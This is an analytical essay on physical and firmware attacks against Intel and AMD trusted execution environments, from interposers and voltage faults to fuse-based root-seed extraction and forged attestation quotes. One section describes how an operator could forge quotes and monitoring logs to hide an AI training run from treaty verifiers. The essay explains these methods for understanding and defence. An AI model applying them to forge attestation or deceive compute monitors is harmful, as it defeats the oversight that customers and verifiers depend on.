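A check at start-up can find only aliases that already exist. For Battering RAM, researchers from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built an interposer that leaves the address signals alone during start-up, so the check finds nothing wrong. Later, on the attacker's command, it alters some of the signals so that a request for one memory location goes to another.

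The device works with DDR4 memory, and the researchers put its cost at $50. According to a press release from KU Leuven, an attacker needs only limited physical access to the server's motherboard.

On Intel machines, the attack let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will, not just replay old ciphertexts. This was possible because SGX on servers encrypts all enclaves with the same key, so a ciphertext from one enclave still decrypts correctly after another enclave, possibly one the attacker wrote, takes over its address. The researchers used this access to extract the platform's provisioning key, a long-term secret on which SGX attestation depends.

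AMD gives each confidential virtual machine its own key, so one can't decrypt another's data this way. Replay within a single virtual machine still works, and the researchers again bypassed attestation on SEV-SNP, this time with all of AMD's updates installed.

TDX is harder to attack because it stores a 28-bit authentication code with each piece of data, in the memory bits that servers normally use to correct errors. Altered data have about a 1 in 268 million chance of matching the code. The Battering RAM device can restore old data but not the code that was stored with them, so the processor detects the mismatch.

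A more capable interposer could in theory record the data together with its authentication code and later restore both. The old code would still match the old data, and TDX has nothing like the original SGX's version numbers to reveal the replay. Such a device would be considerably harder to build, and that difficulty is currently TDX's main protection against replay on the bus.

### Comparing results and costs

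| Attack | Memory | What the attacker needs | Equipment cost | Result on Intel | Result on AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membuster (2020) | DDR4 | Interposer and control of the operating system | $170,000 to buy one commercial analyser; others from $6,500 a month | Words from documents and queries in SGX; no keys | Not tested |
| BadRAM (2024) | DDR4 and DDR5 | One-time access to a memory module, and control of the system software | About $10 | Start-up checks blocked it on TDX and server SGX | Replay and false attestation on SEV-SNP |
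| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Interposer and the ability to flush the cache | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation key | Not a target |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Interposer and control of the system software | About $50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory; provisioning key | False attestation on updated SEV-SNP |
| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Interposer and a modified kernel | Under $1,000 | Certification key for SGX and TDX | Signing keys of software in a confidential virtual machine |

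All five attacks come from papers that passed peer review at leading security conferences, and the chip makers don't dispute the results. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's design, lists TEE.fail and Battering RAM as papers at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy.

Interposer set-ups have become cheaper, but by less than the usual comparison suggests. Chuang and colleagues, citing the Membuster paper by Lee and colleagues, write that earlier work put the cost of a set-up at around $170,000. In that paper, $170,000 is the purchase price of one commercial analyser. Lee and colleagues also found two that could be rented for $6,500 and $8,000 a month, and they eventually used one belonging to SK Hynix. A $1,000 set-up is about 170 times cheaper than buying the analyser, but only six or seven times cheaper than renting one for a month in 2019.

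It may matter more that an attacker can now buy all the equipment second-hand. The few specialist firms that sell commercial memory analysers know who their customers are. An attacker who owns the equipment can also use it on one server after another for as long as they like.

Attacks that alter bus traffic cost even less because they don't record anything. Lee and colleagues calculated that capturing all the data on a common type of DDR4 bus would produce almost 18 gigabytes per second. Their own equipment recorded only the much smaller stream of addresses and commands, and it still filled up in about 16 seconds. A device that redirects addresses only has to change a few signals at the right moment.

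None of these sums includes the researchers' time, which was probably the largest expense. An attacker who follows a published method avoids much of that work but has to repeat some of it. For example, processor models differ in how they distribute addresses across memory, and Intel doesn't publish these mappings.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) concludes that attacks on memory generally require weaker capabilities than fault injection, and that some work through software alone. In fault injection, an attacker disturbs a chip, for instance through its power supply, until it makes an error the attacker can exploit.

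### What nobody has shown

The reading attacks require changes to the server's system software as well as an interposer. TEE.fail requires a modified kernel, as Schneier also notes. Even the simplest version of Membuster relied on a modified SGX driver to translate addresses on the bus into the victim program's addresses. A technician who can open the server but has no administrator's password would struggle to repeat either experiment. But a company that owns the server, or a state that runs its own data centre, already controls the operating system.

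The attacks also don't let someone copy the memory of a running server. An interposer sits between the memory module and its socket, and Lee and colleagues' attacker installs it before the machine starts. An attacker who switches off a running server to install one loses whatever was in protected memory. The interposer records only what the server does afterwards, so it is better suited to capturing keys that return to memory after every restart than data that a customer processed last week.

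There is no known case of anyone using these attacks outside research, but that is weak evidence that nobody has. Software cannot detect a passive interposer, and signatures made with a stolen key are valid. The server's operators are best placed to notice the device, but they may have installed it themselves.

Nobody seems to have published a larger attack on main memory in 2026. Sakurai, writing in September, still treats TEE.fail and Battering RAM as the two practical examples to defend against. There appears to be no published interposer that alters DDR5 traffic while a server is running. If one existed, the next question would be whether it could restore TDX's authentication codes together with the data.

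Researchers have also used interposers on other connections. *Hello Again* (2026) describes one placed between the processor and the flash chip where AMD and Intel computers store security settings. Some of these chips have a counter that can only go up, so that the computer can recognise an old copy of its settings. The researchers found that certain chips leak the key that protects the counter, and that AMD's use of the counters allowed an attack even when the chip was sound. They could then guess Windows sign-in PINs by brute force. Their test machines included a laptop. The attack doesn't touch encrypted main memory, but it exploits the same lack of freshness as BadRAM.

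These attacks also seem not to have succeeded against GPU memory so far. The GPUs in AI data centres use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips inside the same package as the GPU. There is no socket for an interposer, so an attacker would have to open the package without destroying it. Gu and colleagues report that Nvidia's threat model excludes this kind of probing.

Papers disagree on whether an attacker who tapped HBM would find encrypted data. *Confidential LLM Inference* reports that Nvidia's B100 encrypts HBM, but this was untested because no cloud provider yet offered a B100 with confidential computing switched on. *CloakLM* (2026) reports that neither Hopper nor Blackwell GPUs encrypt HBM, because encryption would slow every memory access, and that model weights are stored as plain text behind access controls. If *CloakLM* is right, anyone who managed to tap HBM could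 read the weights directly, without dictionaries or stolen keys.

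## Are there other routes to a processor's root secrets?

Bus attacks can steal only keys that pass through main memory. On AMD's processors, the key that signs attestation reports belongs to a security co-processor, a small Arm core inside the processor with its own memory. That is probably why TEE.fail obtained software keys from an AMD server but not the attestation signing key. Other researchers have reached that key by disturbing the co-processor's power supply and, in 2026, through software alone. Both attacks also exposed the secret from which the chip derives its signing keys, which is a much greater loss.

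### From fuses to signing keys

A processor's identity begins with its root seed, a number unique to each chip. The manufacturer writes the seed into fuses, tiny elements on the silicon that a high-voltage pulse changes permanently. When the machine starts, a boot program built into the chip reads the seed, and the co-processor derives its attestation key from it.

AMD's first SEV processors derived one fixed key, whatever firmware they ran. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, point out that AMD couldn't revoke this key, so an attacker who extracted it through a firmware bug could keep forging reports after AMD fixed the bug. For SEV-SNP, AMD therefore made the key depend on the firmware version.

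It did this with a chain of hashes. Suppose version numbers ran only from 0 to 5. The root seed would be the value for version 5, its hash would be the value for version 4, and so on down to version 0. A chip running version 3 would hash the seed twice, derive its key from the result and block access to the seed until the next restart. Someone who broke into version 3 could keep hashing to get the values for versions 2, 1 and 0, but would have to reverse the hash to get the value for version 4. The real version numbers go up to 255, and the chip repeats the process for each main piece of firmware.

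If an attacker steals the key for firmware version 3 through a bug, AMD can release a repaired version 4. Verifiers then stop accepting version 3, and the stolen key becomes useless. But an attacker with the root seed can also calculate the keys for version 4 and for versions AMD hasn't released yet. AMD's server supplies certificates by chip and version number, so reports forged with these keys pass the usual checks, and new firmware can't restore trust in the chip.

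AMD also lets cloud companies load their own signing key. According to *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, this key reaches the chip over a channel that relies on the chip's attestation key, so the cloud company's key gives no independent protection.

### Voltage faults on AMD's co-processor

A chip calculates correctly only within a certain range of voltages. A very short drop can flip a bit or make a processor skip an instruction. If this happens during a security check, the check may pass when it should fail.

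Buhren and Krachenfels's team targeted the moment when the boot program checks AMD's public key. The co-processor uses that key to verify the rest of its firmware, so if it accepts an attacker's key instead, it will run whatever the attacker has signed. After each failed attempt, the equipment restarts the server and tries again. Once the team had tuned the timing, between one in 500 and one in 800 attempts succeeded. Success took an average of 13.5 minutes on a Zen 1 processor and 46.5 minutes on a Zen 3. Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3 were the only generations on the market that supported SEV.

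The attack equipment cost about $42 and was small enough to fit inside a server case. Preparing the Zen 3 machine took less than four hours.

An attacker with access to a customer's server could use the method to load altered firmware and decrypt a virtual machine's memory. The customer's attestation check would still succeed, because altering the co-processor's firmware doesn't change the measurement of the virtual machine.

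The team also extracted the chips' secrets. They derived the Zen 3 chip's attestation keys for every possible combination of firmware versions. As proof, they published signatures over the title of their paper, which anyone can check against public keys from AMD's servers. With this version of the attack, an attacker can buy a processor, extract its secrets in a private laboratory and then attack customers' servers remotely.

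The versioned keys didn't stop the attack because they depend on the version number in the firmware's header, not on what the firmware does. AMD's signature normally guarantees that the number belongs to that firmware. Once the co-processor accepted the team's own firmware, they could label it version 255, and the boot program gave it the value at the top of the chain.

Buhren and Krachenfels suggest deriving the key from a hash of the firmware, so that altered firmware would receive a useless secret. But even a harmless update would then change the key, and chips could no longer produce valid keys for older versions, which AMD currently supports. The change also wouldn't help if someone read the seed directly from the fuses.

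AMD acknowledged the findings but gave no official statement. A firmware update could not remove the weakness, because the attack disturbs a program permanently built into the chip. Buhren and Krachenfels concluded that SEV's remote attestation "must be considered broken" on all three generations.

Voltage faults also affect Intel's SGX enclaves. An earlier attack, VoltPillager, used direct access to the voltage regulator to cause errors in them. It worked even on machines where an update had stopped software from changing the voltage.

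### The EPYC Milan root seed

In 2026, *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* reported extracting the same kind of seed without opening the server. The attack was on EPYC Milan, AMD's Zen 3 server line and the first with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs administrator control of the machine and the ability to replace the firmware stored on its motherboard, both of which a data-centre operator normally has. The attacker can replace the firmware remotely through the controller that data centres use to manage servers.

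The attack has two parts. The first, MilanLaunchy, runs the attacker's code on the co-processor. Milan's firmware could be encrypted, and AMD's signature covered the encrypted version. An attacker could therefore change the decryption key, and so the decrypted program, without invalidating the signature. The researchers controlled just enough of that program to make the co-processor jump to their own code.

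AMD had disclosed this flaw in 2021 without technical details. It stopped distributing encrypted firmware for Milan and raised the version number. A Milan chip will still load the old firmware, because its boot program can't be changed and doesn't reject older versions. Someone who reloads the old firmware can run code on the co-processor, but the hash chain limits them to the values for the lowest version, as AMD intended.

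The second part, BadFuse, gets around the chain. After start-up, Milan stops the co-processor's firmware from reading the root seed, but not from setting more of the fuses that store it. A fuse can change from 0 to 1 but not back. If the attacker sets a bit to 1 and the key derived from the seed changes, the bit was 0. Otherwise, it was already 1. The attacker can recover all 256 bits of the seed with one test per bit and a restart after each.

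By the end, every bit of the seed in the chip is 1. The chip can presumably no longer sign reports that match its AMD certificates, but the attacker knows the original seed and can sign such reports elsewhere. AMD had designed error checks that could have detected many of these changes, but the researchers found them switched off.

They also found a second method, which uses Milan's fuses for a custom public key that replaces AMD's. An attacker can set these fuses, sign firmware labelled version 255 and obtain the root seed much as Buhren and Krachenfels did. Either method changes the chip permanently, so an inspector with the right tools might later find evidence of it, whereas a voltage fault doesn't need to alter any fuses.

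AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* (2026) calls MilanLaunchy, the first part, a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021 and says it isn't possible on modern firmware. This is true, but the attacker chooses which firmware to load. The researchers reproduce AMD's reply to the BadFuse report, which said that an internal expert saw no need for action because BadFuse depended on MilanLaunchy, which exploited a known flaw.

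That is not a good answer, because the first part of the attack remains possible on Milan for as long as the chip is in use, despite the 2021 update. BadFuse could also start from any other method of running code on the co-processor.

### Later AMD processors

Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors also check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks MilanLaunchy. The researchers demonstrated BadFuse only on Milan, so it is unclear whether the newer chips protect their fuses properly. There seems to be no published voltage attack that extracts the root seed from Zen 4 or Zen 5.

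Attackers may still have had other ways to run code on the newer co-processors. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), a notice from August, describes an attack that requires physical access and lists updates for server processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5. AMD considers the attack outside SEV-SNP's threat model but issued the updates as a precaution. The notice doesn't mention root seeds. In a bulletin from May, AMD (2026) lists a flaw that might let an administrator run code on the co-processor without physical access.

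If any affected chip has the same fuse weakness as Milan, an attacker could have copied the seed before the operator installed the update, and the update would not protect that seed.

In this respect, a stolen seed differs from most recent attacks on SEV-SNP. Fabricked, for example, worked every time without physical access, according to Tom's Hardware. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a related attack that misdirects the co-processor's memory traffic during start-up, so that important protections are never set up. The attack lets an attacker forge valid attestation reports for as long as the flaw is present. But The Hacker News's *Confidential Computing* page reports that AMD has listed a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned further firmware for server makers in December. Verifiers can then refuse reports from unrepaired versions, but refusing them doesn't help if the attacker has the root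 seed.

### Opening the chip

A well-equipped laboratory can also attack the silicon directly. It can remove the packaging, cut or join wires with a focused ion beam, and read their signals with microscopic needles. It can image memory cells with an electron or ion microscope, or shine an infrared laser through the back of the chip and measure how the reflected light changes as the circuits switch.

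Researchers have done this with several kinds of security chip. In 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky dissolved the packaging of a type of Infineon chip that protects keys in PCs, and used needles to read data from its internal wires. In 2017 Shahin Tajik and colleagues in Berlin used laser probing, which doesn't require contact with a chip's wires, to read data that a 28-nanometre programmable chip had decrypted internally.

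A result from early 2025 is more relevant to fused secrets. Raspberry Pi had offered a prize to anyone who could extract a secret from the permanent memory of its RP2350 microcontroller. The security company IOActive succeeded by preparing the chip with an ion beam and imaging the memory cells. The basic method showed the combined value of two neighbouring bits, so it didn't immediately reveal each bit.

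The RP2350 costs about a dollar and uses 40-nanometre technology, which is much coarser than that of a current server processor. Nobody appears to have published a root secret extracted by opening a current Intel or AMD server processor. This could mean that the work is extremely difficult, or that the laboratories able to do it, some of which belong to governments, don't publish.

Outsiders can't easily judge the difficulty from the design either. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* notes that AMD has published no documentation on how it protects the root seed, so the researchers had to reverse-engineer the protections. Milan blocks software from reading the seed, but that wouldn't stop someone with a microscope if the fuse cells themselves reveal their values.

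An attacker would probably destroy some processors while learning the technique, which might make the attack too expensive for a criminal. The cost of the processors would be small for a state. It could buy chips of the same model, practise on them where nobody was watching, and then use the secret of whichever one it managed to read.

### What better memory encryption would leave open

The case for better memory encryption is stronger since TEE.fail. In September 2026, The Hacker News reported on DDRop, a bus attack that uses an interposer costing less than $200 to discard some of the processor's writes to memory. The processor then reads the old data as if it were current. DDRop works against TDX as well as server SGX and SEV-SNP, so TDX's security can no longer depend on devices that replay old memory being hard to build.

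Encryption that never produced the same ciphertext twice would stop the attacks that recognise repeated ciphertexts, and a freshness guarantee would stop DDRop and other replay attacks. Neither would hide the memory addresses that Membuster recorded. They also wouldn't protect the root seed, because attacks that disturb the boot program, set extra fuses or image the silicon don't depend on reading main memory.

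Intel could also move its signing programs out of main memory. AMD already signs its reports on a separate core, and researchers have extracted the keys anyway.

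## What can an operator do with a stolen key?

Someone who steals a certified key can use it to forge quotes wherever a verifier relies on them. A user who accepts a forged quote may send confidential data to a machine whose memory the operator can read.

### Signing for software that never ran

A verifier receives several items with a TDX quote, but only the certificate for the Provisioning Certification Key has to come from Intel. Every honest quote from the server includes a copy of that certificate.

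Someone who has extracted the certification key can forge attestation reports on any computer. They generate their own attestation key, write a statement that Intel's Quoting Enclave generated it, and sign the statement with the stolen key. The verifier has no independent evidence that the enclave took part. Chuang and colleagues used this method to sign arbitrary SGX and TDX reports without any TEE. A forger with the attestation key that WireTap extracted doesn't need a false statement, because the genuine one already certifies that key. A root seed from an AMD Milan chip allows the same kind of forgery with AMD's reports.

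The forger also needs the right measurements, which are often public. Open projects publish their source code and the measurements it produces so that outsiders can compare the two, and a forger can copy those measurements into a false report. The verifier's random number doesn't prevent this, because the forger can put it into a new report and sign that at once. The forger also includes the hash of their own public key, so the user's encrypted connection ends at the forger's computer.

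Intel publishes a library that checks quotes and grades the machine behind each one. Forged quotes from both attacks passed. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the TEE.fail quote got the top grade, UpToDate, even though its measurements were nonsense. Users still have to compare the measurements with the expected values, but a forger can supply the expected values just as easily. WireTap's forged SGX quote got SWHardeningNeeded, the best grade available for that processor model. This grade means that the firmware is current but programs need their own precautions against known flaws. According to the post, an attack takes about 15 minutes with TEE.fail and under 45 minutes with WireTap.

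A forged quote is hard to spot afterwards because its signatures are valid, and an ECDSA signature doesn't show which computer calculated it. Intel takes no part when a server signs a quote, so it has no count of a key's signatures to compare with the server's logs. Even if someone discovers the theft, a verifier who kept every quote can't tell the genuine ones from the forged ones, and has to doubt everything the key signed from the day the operator could first have tapped the server.

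### What protected BuilderNet

BuilderNet assembles users' pending transactions into blocks for the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars a month. Anyone who sees a large purchase before it goes through can buy first and sell at the higher price, which is called front-running. To prevent this, BuilderNet runs all its builders in TDX. According to BuilderNet's *Verifiable system integrity*, those who submit transactions can use attestation to confirm that the operators are running the correct software.

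Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and front-run its users without being caught. Flashbots, the research company that develops BuilderNet, replied that the attack doesn't apply to the real network because the researchers had used a non-production instance in a laboratory. Real operators have to use approved cloud providers, and BuilderNet checks their quotes and also checks their internet addresses against a list.

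This is a reasonable defence of the production system, but it means that Flashbots' choice of operators and the cloud companies' guards are what protect users. A valid quote alone would not have kept a dishonest operator out.

### A GPU in another building

AI services also need evidence about their GPUs, and the researchers could fake this without stealing a second key. Nvidia's attestation reports did not tie the GPU to a particular virtual machine. This normally does little harm, because software inside the confidential virtual machine requests the report from its own GPU, and the Intel quote shows that this software is running. But an operator who can forge the Intel quote can send the verifier's random number to a genuine GPU elsewhere and present its report as coming from a local one.

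Chuang and colleagues tried this on dstack, Phala Network's toolkit for running packaged applications in TDX. The toolkit's paper, *Dstack* (2025), had claimed in September, a month before TEE.fail appeared, that TDX quotes "effectively prevent attestation spoofing attempts". The researchers ran two dstack applications without any TEE protection, a host for programming notebooks and a chat interface for a language model. They still passed Nvidia's check by using a report from a GPU in a different computer. A user of the chat would have seen both the processor and the GPU pass, while the operator could read every message.

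Some developers now tie the two reports together. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes Targon, an AI computing platform that embeds the Nvidia report in the part of the Intel quote set aside for the user's own data, so a single signature covers both. This should stop an outsider from swapping in a different GPU's report, but a forger with the processor's key can sign that part of the quote too.

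Intel's own verification service still collects the evidence separately. It checks the processor's quote itself and forwards the GPU's report to Nvidia, according to Intel's June documentation (Intel, 2026). The GPU can be in a local or a remote server. A newer standard, TDISP, lets a confidential virtual machine attach a device directly, but Trikalinou (2025) warned in *Binding TDISP Platform Attestation Reports for Confidential VMs* that there was no standard way to prove that the device's report and the platform's report came from the same virtual machine. An attacker could replay an old device report for a machine that doesn't have the device.

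Staff at Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are working on a common format for joint results. Their July draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), includes an optional field in which the verifier reports whether all the components are "provably bound to each other". The verifier can answer true, false or unknown. The draft specifies how to report the answer, but not how to establish it.

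No published binding seems able to withstand the theft of the processor's key. If the GPU signed the identity of the virtual machine it was connected to, an operator could no longer use a report from someone else's GPU. But the operator could still connect a fake virtual machine to their own GPU and read the data on the way in.

### One secret for a whole network

Secret Network is a blockchain that runs contracts on encrypted data. Its validators, the computers that process transactions, all keep the same master key in SGX enclaves. Seto and colleagues joined the project's test network with a forged attestation and received this key. Chuang and colleagues instead extracted one node's private key from its Secret enclave and used it to obtain the master key. At the time, the network's currency had a total market value of about $57 million.

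A stolen attestation key lets the thief pose as one machine, and verifiers can stop trusting that machine. If the stolen key is a shared master key, expelling the machine that leaked it does little, because the thief can already decrypt everyone's private transactions. The network has to replace the key on every validator. The old key still decrypts any earlier transactions the thief has copied, and copying them is easy because every participant can access the blockchain's records.

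Secret's designers had an earlier warning, because SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reported that two processor flaws disclosed in August 2022 had put the same master key at risk.

Adding operators makes a key leak more likely. If each of 100 operators has an independent 1% chance of leaking the key, the chance that at least one leaks it is 63%. But adding operators also helps protect the correctness of results. As the engineer at Ritual points out in *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, when many operators run the same computation, one honest operator is enough to expose a false result.

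### How many machines can one key invent?

The damage from a single stolen key depends on which machines the verifier accepts. If it accepts any genuine Intel processor, the thief can certify any number of attestation keys and present each one as a separate virtual machine. All the forged quotes contain the same Intel certificate, which identifies one processor, and the thief can't change that without invalidating Intel's signature. But a real server can host many confidential virtual machines, so a repeated identifier isn't suspicious in itself. The verifier has to count the virtual machines that share an identifier and set a limit.

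Several blockchain projects relied on the quote alone. On a test network, the TEE.fail researchers got a forged quote past Automata's software, which lets blockchains check Intel quotes. According to the post by Ritual's engineer, this software is deployed on 11 live blockchains, though some of the projects that use it have additional checks. The engineer also reports that every network that published a response to the attacks either already required more than a valid quote to join or added such a requirement afterwards.

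The alternative is enrolment, in which the verifier records the identities of approved processors in advance and rejects all others. An operator with a stolen key can then use it to pass as only one machine on the list. Chuang and colleagues recommend the strictest version, a list of individual processors known to be in secure places.

Intel has designed a scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsement, for data-centre owners to enrol their machines. When the owner installs a server, the server generates an identifier. The owner signs a statement that this identifier belongs to its inventory, and the processor includes the identifier in every quote. *Mind the Gap* (Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, 2026) points out that a colluding operator could remove an endorsed server from the building, and its quotes would still pass until the endorsement expired or the owner updated the inventory.

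Enrolment works well against a stranger who has stolen one key, but much less well against the owner of the enrolled machines, who can repeat the attack on each of them. Gloria Z's example of a site with 10,000 GPUs would need 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each. At 15 minutes per server, a single interposer set-up could extract all their keys in about 13 days of continuous work. In that example, the operator only has to divert 1% of the computing, so extracting keys from about 13 servers would be enough and would take just over three hours. The real times would be longer, because these estimates leave out opening each server, fitting the interposer and restarting. Even at a full day per server, the operator could extract the 13 keys within two weeks.

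### Revocation and the unnoticed theft

Intel can revoke the certificate of a key it knows is stolen, and verifying software rejects quotes that depend on a revoked certificate. Nvidia runs a similar service for GPU certificates, and Intel's verification service consults it. The WireTap and TEE.fail researchers reported their attacks to the chip makers. A thief would not, so Intel could revoke the certificate only if someone else noticed the theft.

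A careless thief might reveal the theft by using the same processor identity in two cities at once or by claiming to run more virtual machines than one server could. Targon permanently ties each confidential virtual machine to the internet address from which it first passes attestation, which should catch some stolen keys used elsewhere. But an operator who owns the real server can avoid all these signs by leaving it running and sending the forged quotes from the same address.

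A stolen key might also stop working before anyone detects the theft. According to *Proof of Cloud*, Intel's certification key depends on both the processor and the version of the platform's security firmware. When an update raises that version, the server gets a new key, and a verifier who requires the new version rejects anyone who has only the old key. But an operator who still has an interposer in place can extract the new key.

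Verifiers also find it hard to insist on the latest version, because honest users need time to update. SGX.Fail found that slow updates had forced Secret Network and the video player PowerDVD to trade security against usability. The sample result in the draft by Kostal and colleagues gives a positive overall verdict on a machine whose Intel firmware it lists as out of date, with two open security advisories. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the format allows a verifier to accept such a machine. In Intel's sample output for GPUs, the certificate chain for the attestation report expires at the end of 9999, so a key with such a certificate would in practice never expire by itself.

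An owner who suspects a theft can also factory-reset the server. Under Intel's endorsement scheme, this gives the server a new identifier, and endorsements of the old one no longer count. A reset would help an honest company that finds an interposer in one of its machines. But a rogue operator has no reason to reset a server whose key is still useful, and could attack the server again after a reset.

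### A false report on an AI workload

Suppose the 13 servers belong to a country that has agreed not to train large models. For each server, the verifier expects an Intel quote with the fingerprint of an agreed monitoring program, Nvidia reports for its eight GPUs, and the program's log of the server's work.

The operator forges the 13 quotes. They contain the correct fingerprint and the verifier's latest random number, and Intel's library accepts them. The Nvidia reports can be genuine, because they cover the GPUs' firmware and not the job the GPUs are doing. The verifier believes the log only because the quote identifies the program that wrote it, so the operator can now make up the log. It might show that the GPUs spent three months answering chat requests when they were in fact training a new model. The false quotes would hide the code, the training data and the new model's existence.

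To use the GPUs at a secret site, the operator could also relay their reports from there and claim that they had never moved. Using one GPU's report for every server is riskier, because Intel's sample output lists a separate identifier for each GPU, and a verifier who keeps records would notice the same identifier in several servers.

A stolen key would also put confidential tests at risk. A verifier might want to ask the country's models secret questions inside a TEE, so that the developers couldn't prepare for them. If the operator forged a quote, the questions would go to the developers instead, who could then train the model to give acceptable answers.

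Even an accurate report would cover less than a treaty might need. The draft by Kostal and colleagues assumes that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, but large training runs normally use those links. It is meant for customers who want to protect their data in Microsoft's cloud. A verifier accounting for a whole training run would need a different format.

A stolen key doesn't change how much electricity the servers use or how many chips are in the building. If 13 servers draw as much power as a training run would while their logs show light chat traffic, a verifier with an independent power meter has reason to ask for an explanation.

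## Can the chip makers repair it?

Intel and AMD could build new chips that resist interposers, but neither company has promised to. In October 2025, AMD said in response to TEE.fail that it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because SEV-SNP isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Intel left its position on interposers unchanged the same day. After WireTap and Battering RAM, it had decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws.

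### Outside the threat model

Both companies had declared these attacks out of scope before anyone demonstrated them. AMD's notice cites a table in its January 2020 technical paper on SEV-SNP. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025), a reissue of a paper Intel first published in 2021, includes a table showing that server SGX does not protect against a hardware attacker who alters or replays memory. According to the paper, server SGX's encryption keeps data secret only if the attacker sees the ciphertext once, and not while the system is changing the data. The WireTap attack violated that condition in 2025.

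The argument for excluding physical attacks is that a cloud data centre already has guards and locks, and its customers mostly fear hackers and dishonest administrators. *AMD SEV-SNP*, from the company Confidential.ai, calls physical attacks an architectural exclusion, not a gap for a future version to close. Stopping them would cost substantially more, and is normally the job of whoever hosts the hardware. The customer therefore trusts the cloud company not to tamper with the hardware, even while distrusting its hypervisor.

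This arrangement doesn't suit a customer who distrusts the company itself. Chuang and colleagues stress that people use TEEs because their data sit on servers they don't control. The chip makers have encouraged that use. Johnson and colleagues describe cloud operators who would like to tell customers "you don't have to trust us". In the 2021 slides *SEV-SNP Overview*, Singh recommends AMD's technology for "any scenario where the hosting environment cannot be trusted", although the same slide limits the protection to attacks by a malicious hypervisor.

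Intel now advises anyone who relies on a quote to understand how the machine that produced it is physically protected. The advice is good, but many users bought a TEE so that they would not need to know this.

### Counters in the first SGX chips

Intel has already sold a processor that solved most of this problem. The first SGX chips contained a Memory Encryption Engine, a hardware unit attached to the memory controller, which Gueron (2016), in *A Memory Encryption Engine Suitable for General Purpose Processors*, describes in detail. The engine kept a counter for every 64 bytes of protected memory and changed it at each write. In simplified form, it computed

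C = P ⊕ AES_K(address, counter)

The AES output acts as a pad that hides the plaintext P. Suppose a program stores 0000 twice at one address. If the pad is 1011 the first time and 0110 the second, the ciphertexts are 1011 and 0110, so an observer can't tell that the data are the same.

A counter value must never repeat at the same address, because two ciphertexts made with the same pad reveal the XOR of their plaintexts. The counters were 56 bits long, and Gueron estimates that an attacker would have to write continuously for about eight years to use one up.

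Encryption of this kind makes tampering easier. Anyone who flips a bit of the ciphertext flips the same bit of the plaintext, so an attacker who knew where a program kept a yes-or-no flag could reverse it. The engine therefore stored a 56-bit tag with each piece of data, a checksum that depends on a secret key, the address and the counter. If a tag didn't match, the engine discarded the data and locked the machine until someone restarted it, which also changed the keys, so an attacker had one guess per restart. Even at one millisecond per restart, guessing a tag would take about two million years.

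Tags don't guarantee freshness, however. As *Towards Secure and Efficient DNN Accelerators via Hardware-Software Co-Design* (2026) explains, an attacker can put back old data with its original tag. To detect this, the processor has to know which counter value is current, but it has room for only a few counters on the chip. Gueron's solution was an integrity tree, which lets a small amount of storage on the chip protect a much larger amount outside it.

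### A tree with four blocks

Suppose protected memory consists of four blocks, numbered 0 to 3, and a program has written to them 7, 2, 5 and 1 times. The processor stores these four counters in a fifth block, also in ordinary memory, and keeps only their total, 15, inside the chip. Each data block has a tag that depends on its counter, and the counter block has a tag that depends on the total.

To read block 2, the processor fetches that block and the counter block. It checks the counters against the total of 15, then checks the data against the counter value of 5. Unprotected memory would need only one fetch.

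Writing takes more work. The processor first reads and checks the old contents of block 2 and the counter block. It then raises the counter to 6 and the total to 16, calculates new tags and writes both blocks back, so a single write becomes two reads and two writes. The processor can't skip the first check, because an attacker could then slip an old counter for block 3 into the counter block, and the processor would give it a valid new tag.

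Suppose an attacker has recorded everything and restores the old block 2 with its old tag. The check fails because the tag depends on a counter value of 5, and the counter is now 6. If the attacker restores the old counter block as well, that check fails too, because its tag depends on a total of 15. The chip holds 16, which the attacker can't change from outside. Discarding the write, as DDRop does, fails for the same reason.

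With sixteen data blocks, the processor needs four counter blocks and one more block above them, and a read takes three fetches. Each additional level quadruples the memory the tree can protect and adds another fetch.

### From 96 megabytes to a terabyte

Intel's real tree put eight counters in each block. In the version Gueron describes, a 128-megabyte region held 96 megabytes of the user's data, and most of the rest held counters and tags. A full check took six reads from memory, but two were enough if the right counter was in the engine's small cache of recently used counters.

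Gueron measured how much the engine slowed down a program that plays Go, using ten different inputs. The slowdown ranged from 2.2% to 14% and averaged 5.5%. He chose a program that fitted entirely inside the protected region to separate the engine's slowdown from the other overheads of SGX, so the figure is a poor guide to how a large cloud database would perform.

Developers had begun to run whole applications inside enclaves by the time Intel wanted to expand protected memory on servers from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Johnson and colleagues considered two ways to enlarge the tree. One was to store more counters on the chip, but this storage grows in proportion to the protected memory. At Gueron's ratio, a terabyte would need 32 megabytes on the chip, more than the 24-megabyte last-level cache of the Xeon Silver 4314 server processor.

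The other way was to add levels, each multiplying the protected memory by eight. Four extra levels would cover 384 gigabytes, so a terabyte needs five. The table applies the original design's proportions to a terabyte of data.

| | Original design | Same design, scaled up |
|---|---|---|
| User's data | 96 MB | 1 TB |
| Counters and tags for the data | 24 MB | 256 GB |
| Higher levels of the tree in memory | 1.7 MB | 18 GB |
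| Storage inside the chip | 4 KB | 4 KB or less |
| Memory reads for a full check | 6 | 11 |

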